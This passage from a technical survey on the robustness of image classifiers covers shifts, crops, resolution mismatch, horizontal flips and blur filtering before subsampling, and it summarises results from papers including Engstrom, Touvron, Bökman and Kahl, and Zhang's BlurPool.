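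### Training against the worst transformation

A harder test is to find the shift that does the most harm. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) combined shifts of up to about 10% of the image size (24 pixels for ImageNet) with rotations of up to 30 degrees. It tested all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet after four kinds of training.

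| Training | Unaltered images | One random shift and rotation | Worst shift | Worst shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random crops | 70.81% | 59.09% | 45.17% | 16.52% |
| Standard, with random crops | 75.96% | 63.39% | 60.42% | 31.42% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 45.72% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten shifts and rotations | 76.14% | 73.19% | 61.18% | 52.76% |

Training on random crops raised accuracy under the worst shift by 15 points, so it does teach a network something about position. Augmenting with random shifts and rotations helped much less than one might expect. The network trained this way was about as accurate under the worst shift as one trained without random crops, perhaps because the new augmentation had replaced the crops instead of adding to them. It was also more accurate on altered images than on unaltered ones, which again suggests that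 it had adapted to its training images.

For the last row, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image, ran the network on all ten and updated the weights using only the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as standard training. The method recovered 21 points against the worst combination of shift and rotation, but less than one point against the worst shift alone, so nearly all of the benefit was against rotations.

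Classifying several randomly moved and rotated copies of each test image and taking a majority vote recovered a little more accuracy. With both methods, worst-case accuracy reached 56% on ImageNet, rose from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10, and rose from 26% to 98% on MNIST. This suggests that robustness is easier to learn on small, simple images.

Following the gradient of the loss, the usual way of finding harmful changes to individual pixels, worked poorly here because the loss rises and falls many times as an image moves. It reduced ImageNet accuracy only to 63.1%, while the worst of ten random tries reduced it to 47.8%. Claims of shift robustness that rest on gradient searches are therefore unreliable. Pixels pushed out of the frame do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues padded the images with black so that nothing was lost, and trained a network on padded images,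 ten random tries still cut its accuracy from 73.6% to 29.5%.

### Invariance that carries over to new objects

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, reach a more favourable conclusion about learning. They asked whether a network that has learned an object in one place can recognise it in another, as people can. They shrank each item to 50 × 50 pixels and placed it at the left edge of a black 224 × 224 canvas. They trained a network on those images and tested it on the same items across the whole canvas.

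Most networks that started from random weights recognised items only near the trained position. DenseNet-121 was the exception, and Biscione and Bowers could not establish why. Global average pooling gave VGG16 98% accuracy across the canvas, but ResNet-50, which also has it, still failed in a checkerboard pattern of the kind that strides produce.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in every case. After learning handwritten letters at one position, a pretrained VGG16 recognised 84% of them across the canvas, compared with 5% without pretraining, which is close to chance (3.8%). Pretraining on letters that appeared everywhere on the canvas also worked. VGG16 then learned digits at a single position and recognised 97% of them across the canvas, so what it had learned about position also applied to new symbols.

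Biscione and Bowers conclude, however, that every class has to appear at every position during training. In one experiment they divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each. Although the training images covered the whole canvas, the network did not learn to recognise a letter outside its own area. When they left one quarter of the canvas empty in another experiment, the network generalised only partly to that quarter.

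Later training can also weaken the invariance. In one case, networks learned to classify rendered 3D objects all over the canvas, then trained further on the same objects at one position. Their accuracy across the canvas fell from at least 95% to 79.56%. To test whether the networks had been invariant to new objects, Biscione and Bowers compared their features for the same item at different positions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means as different as the features of two different items. The score was almost always below 0.2 before training. It rose to 0.83 on unfamiliar datasets after training on objects at all positions, then fell again after further training at a single position.

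These results conflict less with those of Azulay and Weiss than the titles of the two papers suggest. Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network could still classify one of 10 or 26 isolated items after a large shift. Azulay and Weiss counted every change in the predicted label after a one-pixel shift, with 1,000 possible labels, many of them closely related. A network can pass the easier test and still change its predictions on difficult photographs. In the experiments that pretrained on simple datasets, the items also had the same size and black background, whereas Azulay and Weiss's CIFAR-10 test varied both.

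Pretraining on ImageNet helped networks recognise letters on a black canvas in new positions, even though these images look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Learned invariance can therefore extend to images unlike the training set, though it is less reliable on them. Unlike the invariance of a stride-1 network, it can also disappear when the weights change.

### Objects look larger in training than in testing

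Random cropping also changes the apparent size of objects, and the usual test procedure does not reproduce this change. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) worked out the difference in size in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*.

Suppose that an object spans a fraction q of the width of a square photograph, and that the training crop is square and spans a fraction σ of the width. Resizing the crop to 224 pixels makes the object 224q/σ pixels wide. The usual test procedure first resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels, so there the object is 256q pixels wide. The ratio is

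test size / training size = σ × 256/224.

The crop's area, σ², is uniform between 0.08 and 1, so the average of σ is

(2/3) × (1 − 0.08^1.5) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.71.

The average ratio of an object's size in the test to its size in training is about 0.8, and for the smallest training crops it is about a third. For example, an object that spans half the photograph is 128 pixels wide in the test but 158 pixels wide in a training crop with σ = 0.71.

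Enlarging the test image corrects this up to a point. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel crops and tested it at other sizes, with the crop always covering the same proportion of the picture.

| Test size in pixels | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

The best size, 288 pixels, is close to 280, which is 224 divided by 0.8. Accuracy falls at larger sizes partly because global average pooling then averages over more positions, 14 × 14 at 448 pixels instead of 7 × 7 at 224. This makes the averages less spread out than the ones the final layer was trained on.

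The remedy is to retrain only the classifier and the last batch normalisation layer, which rescales features to a standard range, at the test size. This raised accuracy to 79.0% at the best test size, 384 pixels. It also reduces computing time. A network trained at 128 pixels and adjusted for 224 reached 77.1% in 124 hours of computing, while ordinary training at 224 took 134 hours to reach 77.0%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, whose work on individual classes appears below, follow a standard recipe that also trains at a smaller size than it tests, 176 pixels against 224.

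Small crops add variety to the training images but also make them less like the test images. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range of crop areas fixed and changed how often each area occurred. Accuracy was about 70% with the usual uniform distribution and fell to 63.7% when most crops were very small.

Chou trained 522 small vision transformers and found that the best lower limit on crop area depends on the length of training. With PyTorch's crops and 30 epochs, a limit of 25% of the image area gave 69.7% accuracy and a limit of 2.5% gave 67.1%. With 300 epochs, the smaller limit did better, at 79.8% against 78.9%. The smallest crops seem to determine how strong the augmentation is. When Chou made small crops rarer without removing them, accuracy matched that of an ordinary crop distribution with the same 5.3rd percentile of crop area.

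### Choosing the crop at test time

If a network's answer depends on the crop, some crops must suit an image better than others. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy could improve if the best crop were chosen for each image. They resized each test image to 36 sizes, took crops at nine positions in each, and counted the image as correct if the network labelled any of the 324 crops correctly.

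ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.75% with the standard crop to 96.78% when an image counted as correct if the model classified any of 324 crops correctly. AlexNet's rose from 56.16% to 90.03%. Some of this gain is luck, since 324 random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one 32.4% of the time. But with only the 36 most useful crops, for which guessing would succeed 3.6% of the time, ResNet-50 still reached 94.46%.

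These figures are upper bounds because choosing the right crop requires knowing the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues measured how often at least one framing works, while the worst-case scores from Engstrom and colleagues reflect how often at least one fails. For about one image in five, ResNet-50 misclassifies the standard crop but classifies another crop correctly.

Taesiri and colleagues also compared the nine positions and found that the centre gave the best results on every dataset. On ImageNet its advantage was only a few points despite the photographer's bias, because a crop from one side of a photograph often contains enough to identify the object. The advantage was much larger on two benchmarks designed to be difficult, reaching up to 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet. Enlarging ImageNet-A's pictures before taking the central crop raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09%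 to 14.58%, so some apparent failures to recognise unusual objects are caused by how the picture is framed.

When the correct label is unknown, the simplest approach is test-time augmentation, which means classifying several versions of an image and averaging the results. Touvron and colleagues gained half a point by averaging ResNet-50's scores at two image sizes. Taesiri and colleagues found that averaging over enlarged crops helped on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet but hurt on drawings and sketches.

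Averaging predictions can greatly reduce accuracy when the altered images no longer resemble the training data. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) averaged predictions over 50 versions of each medical image, using a mix of augmentations, and accuracy fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. A ResNet-18 fell from 87.0% to 55.4% on tissue images. The one gain was from 74.2% to 75.8% on skin images. Because the augmentations were mixed, the result does not show what cropping alone would do. A later section covers methods that choose a crop or sampling grid from the image's own content to keep the answer stable.

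### Classes that lose accuracy

Training on random crops can reduce accuracy on some classes even when it raises average accuracy. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with minimum crop areas ranging from 100% down to 8%, using 20 networks for each setting. Lowering the minimum raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

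At the 99% confidence level, 2.6% of the 1,000 classes showed a statistically significant loss. Chance alone would produce at most about ten such classes, so most of the 26 losses are probably real. The share was lower for a small vision transformer (0.7%) and zero for a small ConvNeXt. By the same test, weight decay, a penalty on large weights that has nothing to do with images, harmed 15.3% of classes in ResNet-50, so cropping is not the only technique that affects classes unevenly.

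The damage from random crops can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues kept a pretrained ResNet-50's features fixed and trained a new classifier on them for iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class was 70% when the ResNet-50 was pretrained without random crops and 30% when it was pretrained with them.

Their explanation is that a crop may change what an image shows while its label stays the same. A network that fits such examples perfectly must misclassify some real images. How small a crop can be before this happens varies between classes, so using the same minimum crop size for every class favours some over others.

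Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that part of the harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Many photographs fit more than one class, but the original labels allow only one answer. When they rescored the networks with revised labels that accept every plausible answer, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. The strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy for "barn spider".

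The remaining losses often involve pairs of related classes. A small crop of a car may show little except a wheel but is still labeled "car", so the network learns to predict "car" for pictures of wheels, and accuracy on "wheel" falls. Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off strong cropping for the classes that lost accuracy. This failed because it changes the crops of the wrong class, in this example wheels instead of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the augmentation for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%.

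Random cropping may start to reduce accuracy sooner on small images. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) repeated the cropping experiment on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and average accuracy fell faster than it had on ImageNet. One reason the paper suggests is that removing the same proportion of an image removes a different number of pixels depending on the image's original size.

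### Shape and texture

A crop that shows only part of an object may hide its outline but usually keeps its texture, so cropping might encourage a network to rely on texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), using images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. They define shape bias as the share of shape matches among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The table compares networks trained on random crops with those trained on central crops.

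| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, central crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered the shape bias of all four networks and raised their accuracy on ImageNet. Cropping explains only part of the texture bias, since even with central crops every network classified by texture more often than by shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for longer with colour distortion, blur, noise and a minimum crop area of 64%. It classified by shape rather than texture 62.2% of the time, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

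*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the premise of a texture bias, based on experiments that suppress image features in a controlled way. If images with conflicting cues are a poor guide to what networks normally use, the comparison between crops is also weaker evidence. Accuracy on sketches is a separate check, because sketches have outlines and almost no texture. Training with colour distortion, blur and noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 29.8%. Raising the minimum crop area to 64% added only another 1.1 points and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.9% to 73.5%.

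## Horizontal flips

Most training recipes crop photographs at random and also mirror each one left to right half of the time. A mirrored otter is still an otter, so the label should stay the same. A stride-1 CNN with circular padding and global pooling is exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, but it is not guaranteed to be invariant to flips.

### Why a mirrored image needs a mirrored filter

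Write Fx for the mirror image of a row of pixels x, so that (Fx)(n) = x(−n). A filter with weights w(k) responds to the mirrored row at position n with

Σₖ w(k) x(−n − k) = Σⱼ w(−j) x(−n + j),

where j = −k. The right-hand side is the response of the original row to the mirrored filter, read at position −n. Filtering a mirrored image therefore gives the same result as filtering the original with the mirrored filter and then mirroring the response. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive the same identity for rotations. A single filter is equivariant to flips only if it is its own mirror image, and most edge detectors are not.

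The filter from the earlier examples, (−1, 1), detects a change from dark to bright. The table shows the outputs of this filter and its mirror image on the signal 0, 1, 1 and on the flipped signal.

| Step | 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to (−1, 1) | 1 0 | 0 −1 |
| Sum after ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Response to (1, −1) | −1 0 | 0 1 |
| Sum after ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| Total for both filters | 1 | 1 |

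The flip turns the rise into a fall, so the response is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. With both filters present, the flip only swaps their two sums. A classifier is then invariant to the flip exactly when it gives the two sums equal weight.

### Three routes to flip invariance

Flip augmentation trains the network on each photograph and its mirror image without changing the architecture. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, points out that random flips are wasteful because, on average, half of the images appear the same way round in two successive epochs. N photographs therefore yield only 1.5N different inputs out of a possible 2N. Flipping each image in every other epoch yields all 2N. This raised a small CNN's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.92% to 94.01%. The gain is tiny, but Jordan found an improvement in all 24 CIFAR-10 training configurations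 he tried, with 400 runs of each.

Flip averaging runs a finished network f on both versions and averages the outputs:

g(x) = ½ [f(x) + f(Fx)].

Flipping twice restores the image, so g(Fx) = ½ [f(Fx) + f(x)] = g(x). This makes g exactly flip-invariant for any network, even an untrained one, but each prediction takes two passes. Jordan averages the outputs for six views: the image, a copy moved one pixel up and left, a copy moved one pixel down and right, and the mirror images of all three. This raised accuracy from 93.2% to 94.0%, but the average is not exactly flip-invariant, because mirroring the input moves the shifts onto the other diagonal of the original image.

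Group convolution builds the mirrored filters into the network. The first layer applies each filter in both orientations with the same weights, producing a pair of feature maps. Flipping the image mirrors both maps and swaps them. A filter in the next layer takes both maps of every pair as input, so its mirrored copy must also take them in the opposite order. The outputs again form pairs, so any number of layers can repeat the construction. ReLU preserves the pair structure, as it does for shifts. Pooling over all positions and both maps at the end makes the class scores invariant to flips.

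Cohen and Welling also included quarter turns, which gives each filter eight versions. The extra versions add no weights, but the layer takes as much computation as an ordinary layer with that many filters. To keep the number of parameters about the same, they used roughly a third as many filters. The table shows their error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Network | No augmentation | Flips and small shifts |
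|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44 | 9.45% | 5.61% |
| ResNet-44 with eight orientations | 6.46% | 4.94% |

The built-in symmetry reduced error by 3 percentage points without augmentation and by 0.7 with it. Augmentation alone reduced the ordinary network's error by 3.8 points, though it also included shifts. The experiment does not separate the benefit of flips from that of quarter turns. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to transformers by making the patch embedding, attention and position codes equivariant.

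### What networks learn from flipped images

Flip augmentation makes a network only partly invariant to flips. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, trained about 20 copies each of several versions of VGG11, a CNN with 11 weight layers, on CIFAR-10. They measured invariance error as the size of the difference between a network's outputs for an image and its mirror image, divided by the average size of the two outputs. They also trained some networks with a penalty on this difference. All the networks in the table were trained with flip augmentation except those in the first row.

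| Network | Accuracy | Invariance error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no flips | 87.9% | 0.410 |
| Ordinary, flip augmentation | 90.1% | 0.282 |
| With penalty throughout | 89.2% | 0.063 |
| With penalty after the first 20% of training | 90.2% | 0.126 |
| Mirrored filter pairs built in | 89.9% | 0.000001 |

Augmentation raised accuracy by 2.2 points but reduced the invariance error by less than a third. Bökman and Kahl measured the error on training images, so it may be larger on unfamiliar ones. The network with built-in pairs had half as many parameters as the ordinary one and was about as accurate.

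The trained filters show how the networks had become more invariant. In a network trained with the penalty, each of the 64 filters in the first layer was close to symmetric or had a mirrored twin. Filters in a network trained with augmentation alone also had twins, but they matched less closely. To test whole networks, Bökman and Kahl mirrored every filter, reordered the filters to line up with the originals, and averaged the weights of the two versions. If every filter has a twin, averaging should do little harm.

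On CIFAR-10, a network trained with flip augmentation lost 4.0% of its accuracy when averaged with its mirrored version, and one trained with the penalty lost 0.2%. Averaging two separately trained networks led to a loss of 5.1%, so augmentation alone had brought the network only slightly closer to a mirrored structure. The evidence from ImageNet is stronger. Averaging a ResNet-50 with its mirrored version lowered accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe, while earlier work had reported a loss of 20 points for two separately trained ResNet-50s.

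A network can also be invariant to flips on its data without having mirrored pairs of detectors. Elephant skin has creases running in many directions, so a detector for creases at one slant may find some in both the original and the flipped version of every elephant photograph. Bökman and Kahl suggest that a small network may do better by detecting more textures than by detecting each one in both orientations.

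Subsampling can break flip equivariance even when every filter has an exact twin, for the same reason that uneven padding can. When a row of even width is flipped, a three-wide filter with stride 2 lands on the values it skipped before, but on a row of odd width it lands on the same values. Bökman and Kahl trained ResNet-50s with the penalty at two image widths, and the invariance error was 0.070 at 224 pixels and 0.002 at 225. VGG11 avoids the problem because its 2 × 2 pooling windows do not overlap and cover an even row symmetrically.

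### Ensembles trained on flipped images

Individual networks learn flip invariance imperfectly, but their errors can cancel in an ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks trained from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the training set contains every transformed version of every image. This holds at every stage of training and for any input, including images unlike the training data.

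The proof uses a known result that, for very wide networks trained with squared error, the ensemble's output for an image is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on a measure of similarity between images. In the simplest case, a fully connected network, flipping both images does not change their similarity. Flipping the test image therefore has the same effect as swapping every training image with its mirrored copy. Each image has the same label as its mirrored copy, so the sum does not change.

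Gerken and Kessel's experiments used rotations. They trained CNNs on pictures of clothing in four orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the upright digit in 3.85 of the four orientations, compared with 3.41 for a single network. These counts include the upright digit itself, so the ensemble kept its answer for 95% of the rotated digits and the single network for 80%.

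*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the theorem to networks of finite width and to random augmentation, under a condition on the architecture that many networks satisfy. The result still concerns the average over all possible starting weights, which a finite ensemble only approximates. For flips, averaging one network's outputs for an image and its mirror image makes the prediction exactly flip-invariant and takes much less computation than training 100 networks.

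### Halving the computation

Mirror symmetry can also reduce the computation a network needs. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) replaces each pair of mirrored features, a and b, with their sum and difference. A flip swaps a and b, so a + b stays the same and a − b changes sign. In the edge example, the summed ReLU outputs a and b are 1 and 0 for the original signal and 0 and 1 for its mirror image, so a + b is 1 for both, while a − b changes from 1 to −1.

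In a linear layer with c inputs and d outputs, suppose a flip leaves half of each unchanged and changes the sign of the rest. Each output can depend only on inputs that behave the same way, so half of the weights must be zero. The layer multiplies by two matrices of size d/2 × c/2, which takes cd/2 scalar multiplications instead of cd. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU need an extra step, because applying one directly to a − b would give an output that does not simply change sign under a flip. The network converts the features back to a and b, applies the function, and converts them again.

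Bökman and colleagues built mirrored versions of several architectures and trained them on ImageNet with the original recipes. The table gives accuracy, billions of arithmetic operations per image, and images processed per second, with the ordinary network first in each cell.

| Network | Accuracy | Operations | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 82.6% / 82.6% | 60.0 / 30.3 | 1,284 / 1,527 |
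| ConvNeXt-B | 82.0% / 81.3% | 17.0 / 8.6 | 3,890 / 4,094 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 79.7% / 76.8% | 4.3 / 2.3 | 9,649 / 7,851 |
| ViT-H | 84.6% / 84.4% | 168.0 / 87.3 | 431 / 501 |
| ViT-L | 84.2% / 83.4% | 61.9 / 32.2 | 1,064 / 1,204 |

The ConvNeXt variants in the table keep their feature maps at one size throughout, which also avoids the problem with strides. For the largest networks, built-in symmetry halved the number of operations with almost no loss of accuracy. Making the ordinary ConvNeXt-L invariant by flip averaging would take 120 billion operations, four times as many as the version with built-in symmetry. Speed improved much less, by 19% for ConvNeXt-L, because attention and some of the convolutions ran no faster.

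Smaller networks lost accuracy, and the mirrored ConvNeXt-S was also slower than the original. The mirrored version of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, failed to train. Bökman and colleagues suggest that the recipes regularise too heavily for networks with half as many parameters. They trained each network only once and tuned none of the recipes, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. Their most accurate model, at 85.0%, was a ViT-H with mirror symmetry in only the first half of its layers, so it is not guaranteed to be invariant.

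### How often a flip changes the answer

An image has only one horizontal flip, so consistency and worst-case robustness are the same number if each image is compared with its mirror image. In *Prune-and-Merge*, Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a flip changed the predicted label for two pretrained vision transformers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Flips changed 1.12% of the labels from ViT-Base, which is 95.5% accurate on these images, and 3.56% from the much smaller ViT-Tiny, which is 89.2% accurate. Both networks could choose only among the 100 classes, so the rates would probably be higher with all 1,000.

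Their paper is mainly about speeding up transformers by discarding or merging image patches inside the network, which makes flips change more predictions. When they kept half of the patches at each of three layers, a flip changed 5.2% of ViT-Base's predicted labels and 11.6% of ViT-Tiny's. When they kept a quarter, a flip changed 34.6% and 43.4%. Stability measured on a full model therefore may not carry over to a compressed version.

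The effect of flips also depends on the kind of image. *GC-LIF* (2026) tested spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, on rotated images and then on a set that also included mirrored ones. Adding mirrored images lowered the accuracy of networks without built-in symmetry by 0.1 to 6.8 points on digits and written characters, and by at most 0.61 points on CIFAR photographs.

### When a mirror image means something else

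Flip invariance is a mistake when an image and its mirror image have different meanings. A mirrored "b" is a "d", and a mirrored left-turn sign is a right-turn sign. A flip-invariant classifier gives both signs identical scores, so it cannot tell them apart better than chance if they are equally common. Flip averaging has the same effect, and flip augmentation trains the network on identical pictures with contradictory labels. Swapping the label whenever the image is flipped solves the problem for such pairs. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls flipping one of the simplest and most effective augmentations for CIFAR and ImageNet but warns that it can be unsafe for images of text and digits, such as photographs of house numbers.

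In the spiking networks, adding built-in mirror symmetry to a rotation-equivariant design improved accuracy on clothing images and CIFAR-10, but reduced it by 6.9 points on handwritten Japanese characters and by 7.9 points on CIFAR-100. The direction of the characters' strokes might explain the first loss but not the second, and *GC-LIF* gives no reason for the pattern.

Ordinary photographs also differ from their mirror images. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, define visual chirality as the error from assuming that an image and its mirror image are equally likely. This differs from an object's handedness. A hand has a different shape from its mirror image, but left and right hands appear about equally often in photographs, so hands have little visual chirality. A symmetric object has high visual chirality if people always photograph it from the same side.

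Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to tell original photographs from mirrored ones, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. They used 700,000 Instagram pictures of people. Accuracy was 92% with resized photographs, 80% with random crops, and 74% with random crops after pictures containing text were removed. These three networks scored only 55% to 59% on Flickr photographs, which cover more general subjects. Another network reached 81% on a set of portraits and 60% on a second set of faces that it had not trained on.

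Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the network highlighted writing, the buttoned side of shirt collars, watches on left wrists and phones held up to mirrors. In the portraits, they highlighted the hair parting and the eyes. Lin and colleagues found that about two thirds of the people with a visible parting had it running from left to right, and more than two thirds looked further to the left.

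Some cues came from the camera rather than the scene. The drop from 92% to 80% arose partly because resized photographs kept traces of JPEG compression near their edges. Lin and colleagues give the general rule that a processing step J cannot introduce a preference for one direction if it commutes with the flip F, meaning J(Fx) = F J(x). JPEG compression divides the image into blocks starting from the left edge, so at some widths the blocks fall in different places in a mirrored image, as do the positions that a stride keeps. Demosaicing, in which a camera fills in the two colours that each sensor pixel did not record, has a similar problem. Random cropping hides the traces of either step alone but not of both together. Networks trained on pure noise images confirmed these predictions.

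These results do not show that flip augmentation harms object recognition. A mirrored photograph of a man in a buttoned shirt may be unlikely, but "shirt" is still the right label. The drawback of augmentation in this case is that it uses some of the network's capacity on pictures that rarely occur. However, a perfectly flip-invariant network cannot detect whether someone has flipped a photograph.

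## Filtering before subsampling

As of 2019, few deep networks blurred their feature maps before subsampling them. Zhang explains that simply inserting a blur into a network lowers its accuracy, and that researchers had treated blurring and max pooling as competing ways to shrink a feature map. His method, BlurPool, combines the two.

### Where the blur goes

In max pooling, BlurPool blurs after taking the dense maximum and before subsampling. The table shows this for the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 from the section on subsampling, using a filter that weights each value by one half and each of its two neighbours by one quarter.

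| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Dense maximum | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| After the blur | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 |
| After subsampling | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |
| Global average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without the blur, the two averages were 0.5 and 1. The blur removes this difference by completely cancelling the wave, repeating every two positions, that caused it. The individual values in the two pooled maps still differ, so a later unit that responds only to values above 0.8 would respond to the original signal but not to the shifted one.

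The same change works for other downsampling layers. A strided convolution becomes a convolution with stride 1, followed by ReLU, blurring and subsampling. Average pooling already blurs with equal weights, so Zhang replaced its filter with a stronger one. He left the first strided convolution of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2 unfiltered, because running it at stride 1 on a full-size image would have taken too much computation.

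Blurring before taking the maximum protects less against aliasing than blurring after it, because taking the maximum can create new fine detail. On CIFAR-10, with the widest filter Zhang tried, putting the blur first lowered consistency from 98.8% to 98.6% and accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6%.

### Choosing a filter

Zhang's three main filters are Rect-2 [1, 1], Tri-3 [1, 2, 1] and Bin-5 [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], each divided by the sum of its weights and applied both horizontally and vertically. The one with m + 1 weights multiplies the amplitude of a wave with a wavelength of L positions by cos(π/L)^m. An ideal filter for stride 2 would keep every wave longer than four positions and remove every shorter one.

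| Wavelength in positions | Rect-2 | Tri-3 | Bin-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 92% | 85% | 73% |

All three filters remove the shortest wave, and the wider ones let through less of the detail that causes aliasing. But they also weaken detail that subsampling would preserve. As the last row shows, Bin-5 removes more than a quarter of a wave eight positions long.

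### Gains on clean and corrupted images

Since blurring discards information, Zhang expected that it might reduce accuracy. In his 2019 ImageNet experiments, it raised both accuracy and consistency. The table gives his results for ResNet-50, where consistency compares two random crop shifts of the same image.

| Filter | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.16% | 89.20% |
| Rect-2 | 76.81% | 89.96% |
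| Tri-3 | 76.83% | 90.91% |
| Bin-5 | 77.04% | 91.31% |

The gains of 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points in consistency are modest, since even the strongest filter removed only about a fifth of the disagreements, but they compare well with the gains from adding layers. ResNet-101, which has about twice as many layers as ResNet-50, was only 0.6 points more consistent and 1.2 points more accurate. Every filter improved every architecture Zhang tested. Consistency rose most for AlexNet (4.3 points with Bin-5) and ResNet-18 (3.1 points).

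His CIFAR-10 experiments, with VGG13 and circular shifts, separate the effect of the filter from that of training on shifted images.

| Filter | Consistency, no augmentation | Consistency, shifted training images | Accuracy on shifted images, no augmentation | Accuracy on shifted images, shifted training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 96.6% | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| Rect-2 | 90.5% | 97.6% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
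| Tri-3 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| Bin-5 | 96.3% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Seven weights | 98.1% | 98.8% | 93.0% | 93.2% |

The seven-weight filter alone made the network more consistent than augmentation alone did, and using both made it the most consistent. Without augmentation, stronger filters raised accuracy on shifted images by up to 5.6 points, but they lowered it slightly when the network had trained on shifted images.

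Zhang also trained the blur weights, starting from his fixed values. Accuracy held, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight filter. He attributes the drop to the training loss, which does not explicitly reward shift-invariance, even if the network is capable of it.

Filtering also helped somewhat on damaged images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the ImageNet test images, Bin-5 lowered ResNet-50's average error from 60.6% to 58.1%. On ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of gently changing images, it lowered the average flip probability from 7.9% to 6.9%, and from 4.9% to 3.8% when the picture slides sideways. Predictions flipped slightly more often under brightness changes, which have little to do with fine detail.

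Filtering before subsampling adds little computation. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, taking the maximum at every position added 3.0% to the running time, and the widest filter added another 9.3%. Averaging over all 1,024 shifts of a 32 × 32 image would multiply the running time by 1,024.

### The limits of a fixed blur

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's Bin-5 networks with their own protocols and found the improvement relatively small. When they shrank a photograph and placed it on a black canvas, a one-pixel shift changed the answer about 15% of the time, compared with 18% to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks in their earlier table. With crop shifts, the filtered networks were stable on images that resembled the training set, but a one-pixel shift changed up to 20% of answers on the least typical images.

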